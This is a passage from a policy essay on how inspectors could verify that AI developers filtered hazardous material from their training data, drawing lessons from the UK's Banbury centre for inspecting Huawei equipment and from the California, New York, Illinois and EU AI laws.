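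Existing proofs also replace the GPU's rounded fractions with whole numbers, so they cover a slightly different calculation from the one it performed. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose to prove samples of the GPU's actual arithmetic instead. By the same formula as for documents, if 1% of the entries in a result are wrong, a random check of 4,605 entries will miss the problem about once in 10^20 attempts. They estimate that their system would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training and that a deployable prototype would take about three years. But the system is a blueprint with 13 unsolved problems, and it does not yet cover reinforcement learning or models that use only some of their weights for each token.

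If proofs become affordable, they could let auditors check material that the supplier cannot legally share, a problem Banbury never solved. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which a developer commits to its data and weights and proves that the data produced the weights. Auditors can then request a calculation on the committed data, such as a count of the documents the approved filter would remove, and receive a proven answer without seeing any publisher's archive. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) builds a similar rule into the training proof, which fails if the developer substitutes a document that the agreed policy does not allow.

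A proof could show that a developer had applied a filter to every document, but somebody would still have to judge whether the filter was effective.

### Secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in a sealed area called a trusted execution environment, where even the machine's owner cannot read or alter it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) explains how someone elsewhere can check which program is running. The processor hashes the program and its settings, then signs a report containing the hash with a key that can be traced to the manufacturer. The report must also include a random number that the person checking sent beforehand, so that the owner cannot reuse an old report.

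The signed report identifies the program but not necessarily the data it reads later. The training program would also have to hash each batch as it reads the data and include those hashes in a signed record. Microsoft's compiler does something similar with source files, but customers have to trust Microsoft's copy of the hashes. With secure hardware, inspectors would rely on the chip's signature instead of the developer's statement.

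Until recently, this protection was mostly limited to central processors, which are too slow to train large models. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) avoids this problem by having an ordinary GPU do the heavy calculation while a secure processor repeats random parts of it. Nvidia has since built the protection into its GPUs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell generation also encrypts the traffic between GPUs, which matters because a large model has to be split across many of them.

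Researchers have begun to use such hardware for audits. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes running safety tests inside it, so an auditor can trust the results without the developer handing over its model. PAL*M (2026) uses secure processors and H100 GPUs to certify properties of large generative models. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes that the technology needs more research and development before governments can rely on it to verify what AI processors are doing.

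The company could instead run only the filter in secure hardware, since filtering takes far less computation than training. The signed record could contain hashes of the raw corpus, the filter and the filtered corpus. It would show that the filter had run, and nobody outside the company would need to read the data. Inspectors would still need another method to connect the filtered corpus to the training run.

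Both sides would want to read the checking program beforehand, the inspectors to make sure that it works and the developer to make sure that it leaks nothing. Lawfare reports that the AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined have demonstrated code that all parties can inspect in this way.

All of this depends on the chip manufacturer. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an attacker who extracts the signing key from a single GPU can destroy the guarantee for everyone. Governments may also distrust foreign chipmakers. Britain would hardly have accepted a Huawei processor's signature as proof of what Huawei's equipment was running, and China might likewise reject an American processor's signature. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that chips designed specifically for verification would take six to ten years to develop and install.

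### Testing the finished model

It would be much simpler to ask the model about the material that the filter was supposed to remove, but its answers are poor evidence about the training data. A low score doesn't show that the data was filtered, since the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored about the same as an unfiltered model whose developers had suppressed its knowledge after training. High scores are also inconclusive, because a model may work out an answer from permitted material or learn it from documents that the filter missed. Inspectors should still ask these questions, because a model that can explain how to make a weapon is dangerous however its developer trained it.

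Inspectors could instead test the model for traces of particular documents. If it predicts a removed document much better than similar texts it has never seen, the developer may have trained on that document. However, the model may also predict the document well because it trained on permitted web pages that quote it at length.

Finding no trace is even less informative. Choi and colleagues found that memorisation was strongest just after the model had seen a text and then gradually faded, so a document from early in the run may leave little sign by the end, even if the model has retained some of the facts in it. *OVIG* (2026) warns that checks limited to a model's final behaviour, or to traces of its data, can miss departures from the agreed training.

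Planted documents would give a clearer signal. Before filtering, inspectors could add harmless documents to the raw corpus, each containing invented facts and enough listed terms for the filter to remove it. If the finished model could reproduce those facts, some unfiltered data must have reached it. If it could not, the inspectors would have learned little, because the model might have been trained on the documents without retaining the facts. The test would also fail if the developer could recognise the planted documents and remove them by hand.

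Developers can undergo tests like these without handing over a model's weights. With the method of Liang and colleagues, a developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses some text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The developer then proves how well the committed model predicts the text. For a model with 13 billion weights, the parts of the proof that the researchers measured took 131 seconds for 512 tokens. But the proof covers only the model's performance, and two models with very different training data could get the same score.

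### The least that would close the gap

Banbury's inspectors needed to know whether the code they had read was the code in the equipment. The least demanding combination that would answer the equivalent question about training data is a commitment, a full rerun of the filter and a random replay of training steps:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the final mixture of data, the filter, the settings and the seed for the starting weights.
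2. Inspectors rerun the approved filter over all the committed data.
3. The developer trains with repeatable arithmetic, saves checkpoints, and hashes the data and weights at every step.
4. Once the developer has handed over the hashes, the inspectors choose steps at random and replay them on machines they control. They also check that the last hash matches the released model.

The same procedure has to cover any later training. For reinforcement learning, the developer would have to commit to the data as the model produced it.

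Combining the commitment with the replay does not require zero-knowledge proofs or secure chips if vetted inspectors can see the data and weights in confidence, as Banbury's staff saw Huawei's source code. The developer could show the inspectors one corpus and train on another if it had not committed to the data, and without the replay the inspectors would have only the developer's word that it had trained on the committed data.

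Inspectors need to replay only a few steps to catch a large mistake. Suppose engineers restarted a run with an outdated list of files and used the wrong data for a tenth of the steps. By the 3/p rule, inspectors would have a 95% chance of discovering this after replaying about 30 steps, fewer than one in 2,000 for a run as long as Gensyn's. They would need to replay about 300 to have the same chance of catching a developer who had falsified only 1% of the run's steps. A developer who tampered with a single step would probably escape detection, so this combination protects less well against a small, deliberate change than a byte-for-byte match did at Banbury.

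## Which parts of the arrangement could be used with AI developers?

Most parts of the arrangement could be used with AI developers. They could admit inspectors to secure premises, let them choose what to examine and tolerate published conclusions, much as Huawei did. Governments should not copy the practice of having the company employ the inspectors, and Banbury's delivery deadlines were too long for an industry that can release a model four weeks after collecting the last of its data. Compelling developers to take part would be harder, because none of the main laws on advanced AI explicitly requires an auditor to check that a safeguard affected the actual training run, and the penalties in the American laws are small.

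### What the law requires so far

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 regulate the largest AI developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. All three make a developer publish a framework describing how it manages catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model gives expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. They also forbid materially false statements about whether the developer follows its framework. The EU's AI Act asks for more about data:

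| Law | In effect | Who checks | Duty to link a safeguard to the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | No independent auditor | None |
| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | No independent auditor | None |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | An auditor hired by the developer, every year | None stated |
| EU, AI Act | Enforcement since August 2026 | The European Commission, when it chooses | None stated |

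Under California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025), developers describe their own safeguards and may black out trade secrets. New York's RAISE Act requires the description to be "in detail" (New York State Senate, 2026). Earlier drafts of the act provided for third-party audits, but the final version omits them (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

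New York could probably use existing law to make developers file a cryptographic commitment to their training data before each training run. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the act gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking power. The act lets the regulator's AI office add reporting requirements that promote safety and transparency.

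SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, gives the auditor access to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit. The auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's main section, which requires the developer, among other things, to follow its own framework. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) interprets this as a shift from documenting safety processes to demonstrating that they work as intended. On that reading, a developer that promises in its framework to filter its training data must let the auditor test whether the data was filtered as promised.

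The act does not specify how thorough the test should be. The words "training run" appear only in a definition used to count a model's computing power. An auditor could look at the filter's settings, interview an engineer and sign the report, but this would miss most of the ways the real training data can differ from what the filter was meant to allow. However, the act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so auditors could set a more thorough test themselves if their profession made replaying training steps a standard practice.

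A developer might also try to keep its filter out of the audit. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that anyone can find elsewhere in much the same form, and filters remove many published papers, so the developer could argue that its filter is not one of the safeguards the law covers. This argument is weak because a model can combine scattered public facts into expert help, but an auditor might have to rebut it before seeing any data.

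In the EU, developers must keep technical documentation that covers where their training data came from and how they cleaned and filtered it. Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the European Commission request this documentation, ask for anything else it needs to assess compliance, and evaluate the model itself if the answers are inadequate. The Commission could therefore ask for training records, but the act does not require developers to create records that would prove which data they used.

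Many other governments are setting up institutions before giving them rights of access. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) counts 30 provisions that make a national authority responsible for evaluation, and 23 that create institutes, toolkits and similar programmes without imposing a duty on anyone. The Banbury centre had expert inspectors from the beginning but lacked the complete code.

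### What researchers have proposed

The idea of confidential audits is older than these laws. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) recommended giving outside auditors privileged, secure access to developers' private information so they could check claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness. It listed the sources of a developer's data among the things auditors might examine.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out a much fuller plan. Auditors would see non-public information about a model's internals, its training and the company's use of computing power, and would interview staff. The plan has four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice. The researchers want the leading companies to reach level 2 soon, which would give auditors deeper access and make them less reliant on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule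 out significant deception by the company only at level 4, and the researchers say that levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

Proving to a sceptic that a developer used its filter probably belongs near the top of this scale, so a level 2 audit might not be enough. The researchers point out that companies already show secrets to financial auditors, prospective buyers, security testers and product laboratories. The Banbury centre is a more demanding precedent, because Huawei employed the inspectors but they reported their findings to a government that suspected China of espionage.

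### Secure premises and dangerous text

Huawei let its source code into the Banbury centre because Huawei itself had accredited the building. AI developers could accept a similar room, but they have more reason to worry about theft. Ten trillion tokens of text, at roughly four bytes each, come to about 40 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. Even a list of the sources and how much the developer used of each would help a competitor.

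Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on site and under a strict non-disclosure agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise information that is too sensitive to share. Summaries may be good enough for contracts or meeting minutes, but not for training data, because the inspectors would again be judging a description of the product instead of the product.

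Illinois allows developers to require reviews to take place on their premises and to restrict note-taking and copying. These protections are reasonable, but a strict developer could use them to block the simplest check. An auditor who can't write down a 64-character hash can't compare it later with the hash of the released model.

AI inspectors would also face a hazard that Banbury did not, because the documents a filter has removed could help someone make a weapon. The developer already has the raw data and the filter, so a thief who broke into its systems could pick out the same documents. The inspectors can avoid creating a second copy for thieves to target by running the filter on the developer's machines and taking away only counts and hashes. A few specialists would still need to read samples to judge what the filter had missed, which they could do in the secure room.

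### Who should employ the inspectors

The UK accepted the conflict of interest in Huawei's ownership of the centre because ownership was meant to guarantee access. In 2013 Kim Darroch, the National Security Adviser, recommended keeping the centre's staff on Huawei's payroll as the best way to ensure "continued complete access" to products, code and engineers. He also found that Huawei's cooperation "appeared exemplary". But Huawei's headquarters was leaving out part of the code, and two years earlier the inspectors had failed to match the code to a released binary.

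An AI developer could make the same case for employing its inspectors itself, because its contracts with publishers may forbid it to show their archives to outsiders. But AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, and an inspector who owned shares would lose money by reporting that a filter had failed. Illinois bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other and from tying the auditor's pay to the findings. Under these rules, the Banbury centre could not have audited Huawei, because it was a Huawei subsidiary.

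The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, who will want to be hired again the following year. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contracts, so that companies cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. They also call for an urgent search for other ways to pay auditors. State laws in New York and Illinois already charge large developers a share of the cost of administering them, and a government could pay its inspectors from a similar levy. It could also give them a legal right to see licensed data, whatever the publishers' contracts say. The industry would bear the cost, as Huawei did, but the inspectors would not work for the company they inspect.

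Inspectors of weapons filters should probably be public employees. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes a recommendation by Merlin Stein and others to use private auditors where the risk is low, the information is not very sensitive and many audits are needed. Weapons filters involve high risks and very sensitive information, and only a few companies train the most capable models.

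### How many inspectors

At the end of 2020 the centre had 39 staff, and a budget for 40, to evaluate a single supplier, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* (2021). The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index covered 13 AI companies, and assigning 40 staff to each would take 520 people. The centre needed about 45 applications for every recruit in 2015, so at that rate a government would need more than 23,000 applications to fill those posts.

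Security clearance would slow recruitment further. During the pandemic, one of the centre's recruits was still waiting for clearance after 12 months. Darroch had warned in 2013 that Britain seemed to have too few people with the skills to fill posts at the centre, GCHQ and the relevant government departments. AI developers compete for many of the same people and can usually pay them more.

The centre's staff numbers are a poor guide to how many people AI inspections would need. They reflect what Huawei was willing to fund and whom the centre could recruit, and a team of that size took nine years to match eight builds. They also exclude the Huawei developers and NCSC staff who worked on those matches.

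Other differences suggest that AI inspectors could manage with fewer people. The centre completed 42 product evaluations in 2019, roughly one per employee, because Huawei sold many products in many versions. One training run can serve a family of AI models, and computers would do most of the work of rerunning filters and replaying training steps. Most of the staff might not need the highest clearance, since someone who only compares hashes never reads a dangerous document. A few dozen inspectors might be able to check the main training runs of all the leading companies if developers kept good records, but several hundred might not be enough if the records were as disorderly as Huawei's.

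### Free choice and deadlines

The NCSC was supposed to have complete freedom to choose which products the centre examined. AI inspectors would need this freedom even more, because a developer that knew which training steps the inspectors would replay could keep accurate records for those steps and falsify the rest.

Developers might object that an unlimited right to choose what to inspect would let officials search unreleased models and unrelated research. A government could answer this by limiting how much inspectors examine but not what they choose. For example, it could let them replay any 300 steps and sample any 3 million documents from each run. The limits should be in legislation, because a "contractual matter" restricted the NCSC's choice at Banbury in 2020.

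Banbury's deadlines would need more changes. Huawei had 12 weeks to deliver hardware and often took longer, whereas OpenAI was still collecting data for GPT-6 Astra four weeks before it released the model. If inspectors had asked for that data on the day OpenAI collected it, the company could have met a 12-week deadline by delivering it two months after the release.

A better rule would forbid the release of a model until the inspectors have its records. Developers could reasonably worry that officials would then delay a product by asking for more and more records, so inspectors should have a deadline too, after which the developer can release the model. Neither side would have to wait long if the developer sent its hashes during training.

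### Checking the inspectors

A firm such as Ernst & Young could audit an AI inspectorate's independence much as it audited Banbury's, by examining budgets, hiring and reporting. The Banbury audit did not assess the inspectors' competence, though. Competence also came up in the Illinois debate, where the Republican leader in the state senate, John Curran, complained that nothing in the bill would stop his neighbour from being an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reports that lawmakers then added requirements for auditors, although TechNet, an industry group, was still dissatisfied. The final act requires auditors to have "demonstrated competence" and experience of working with experts in the safety of advanced models.

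Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation scheme and an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies. This supervision could easily turn into paperwork, but it would be worthwhile even for a small profession if the supervisors tested the inspectors' skills directly, for instance by hiding an unfiltered archive in a corpus and checking whether the inspectors found it.

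### Public reports and levels of assurance

The Oversight Board showed for seven years that officials can publish detailed conclusions about secret work. With AI, a careless report could reveal which dangerous documents a filter had missed, which the public does not need to know. A report could instead identify the model and give how many documents the approved filter should have removed but did not, and how many of the replayed steps matched the developer's record.

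The Banbury centre's reports were vulnerable mainly because ministers could stop them. None has appeared since 2021, and the department responsible did not comment on the decision, according to Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*. In Illinois, a developer must publish a summary and a copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, but the developer decides what to redact, within limits set by the act. The state's attorney general is entitled only to the redacted version, although another clause allows for the possibility that officials might hold the full one. GCHQ, by contrast, received the centre's findings directly.

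Inspectors could also copy the board's practice of stating how much assurance it could give and lowering it when the evidence got worse. The board lowered its assurance in 2018 without having to accuse Huawei of sabotage. The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* instead measure how deeply the auditors looked, so a company could do badly in a level 2 audit. A useful report would state both the depth of the audit and the inspectors' confidence in the result. Brundage and colleagues also want findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under such a rule, a developer that trained a model further would lose its assurance until inspectors had checked the new data.

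The objection to this practice is that Huawei kept selling equipment in Britain after the board lowered its level of assurance. A government can give the level more force by deciding in advance what will happen if the level falls, provided the government has something to withhold.

### What a government could withhold

Britain had stronger powers over Huawei's customers than it was willing to use. The Intelligence and Security Committee found that under the Telecommunications Act 1984 ministers could require operators to buy only approved products, and could require access to source code. Legal advice suggested that using these powers would probably lead to a court challenge. If China attacked through Huawei's equipment, the government planned to press operators to end their contracts, an option the committee called "feeble at best". Even that would have required firm evidence that China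 was responsible.

Britain had some further influence because Huawei saw it as a "friendly face" that could help the company win contracts elsewhere. In 2012 Huawei announced a £1.2 billion investment there. An AI developer whose foreign customers distrust it might value a respected inspectorate for the same reason. This may be a small country's main source of influence, since a developer could leave its market without losing much revenue.

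The most direct threat a government can make to a developer is to stop buying its models. Brundage and colleagues recommend making audits a condition of public contracts, with the strictest requirements in areas such as health and defence. But a state that depends on a model will be reluctant to give it up, just as Britain could not easily remove Huawei's equipment from BT's network. A defence ministry might also prefer a model that had kept its knowledge of weapons. The inspectors should therefore not report to the department that buys the model, and the government should set its conditions before signing a contract and keep a second supplier available.

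States can also withhold permission to operate. In New York and Illinois, large developers will not be allowed to develop, deploy or operate an advanced model without filing a disclosure statement. At present, they have to disclose little more than names, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company covered. Illinois can also fine a developer up to $1 million for skipping its audit or breaking its own framework, and up to $3 million for a repeat violation. These fines are small for a large company, but legislators could build on the filing requirement by making the statement valid only if the developer had committed to its data before training and agreed to inspection.

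The European Commission has more power, because the AI Act lets it fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover and order them to restrict or withdraw a model. Even these powers would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, so a government would have to check such a model before the developer published the weights.

### Access before training

Huawei did not promise to provide its full source code and build environments until six years after the centre opened. By then operators had been installing its equipment for almost ten years, so carrying out a threat to refuse it would have been expensive.

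Huawei could supply the missing code late because it had archived it. But an AI developer cannot recreate the evidence if it has deleted the filtered corpus, overwritten its checkpoints or never recorded the order of its data. Before training begins, a government should therefore insist on access to the whole process, including the raw sources, the filter's settings, the training code, the checkpoints and any data added later.

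It should also test the access immediately. Inspectors could ask the developer to train a small model with its usual tools, then choose one step at random and try to replay it. If data or settings were missing, the replay would probably fail, and the developer would have to correct its records before starting a large run. The centre's first attempt at a match in 2011 was a test of this kind, but Huawei could keep supplying equipment after the attempt failed.

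Illinois risks making a similar mistake. Its act requires developers to keep the full audit report and any text they redact from published documents, but not their training data or checkpoints. When the first auditors arrive in 2028, they may want to examine models trained in 2027 and find that this evidence no longer exists.
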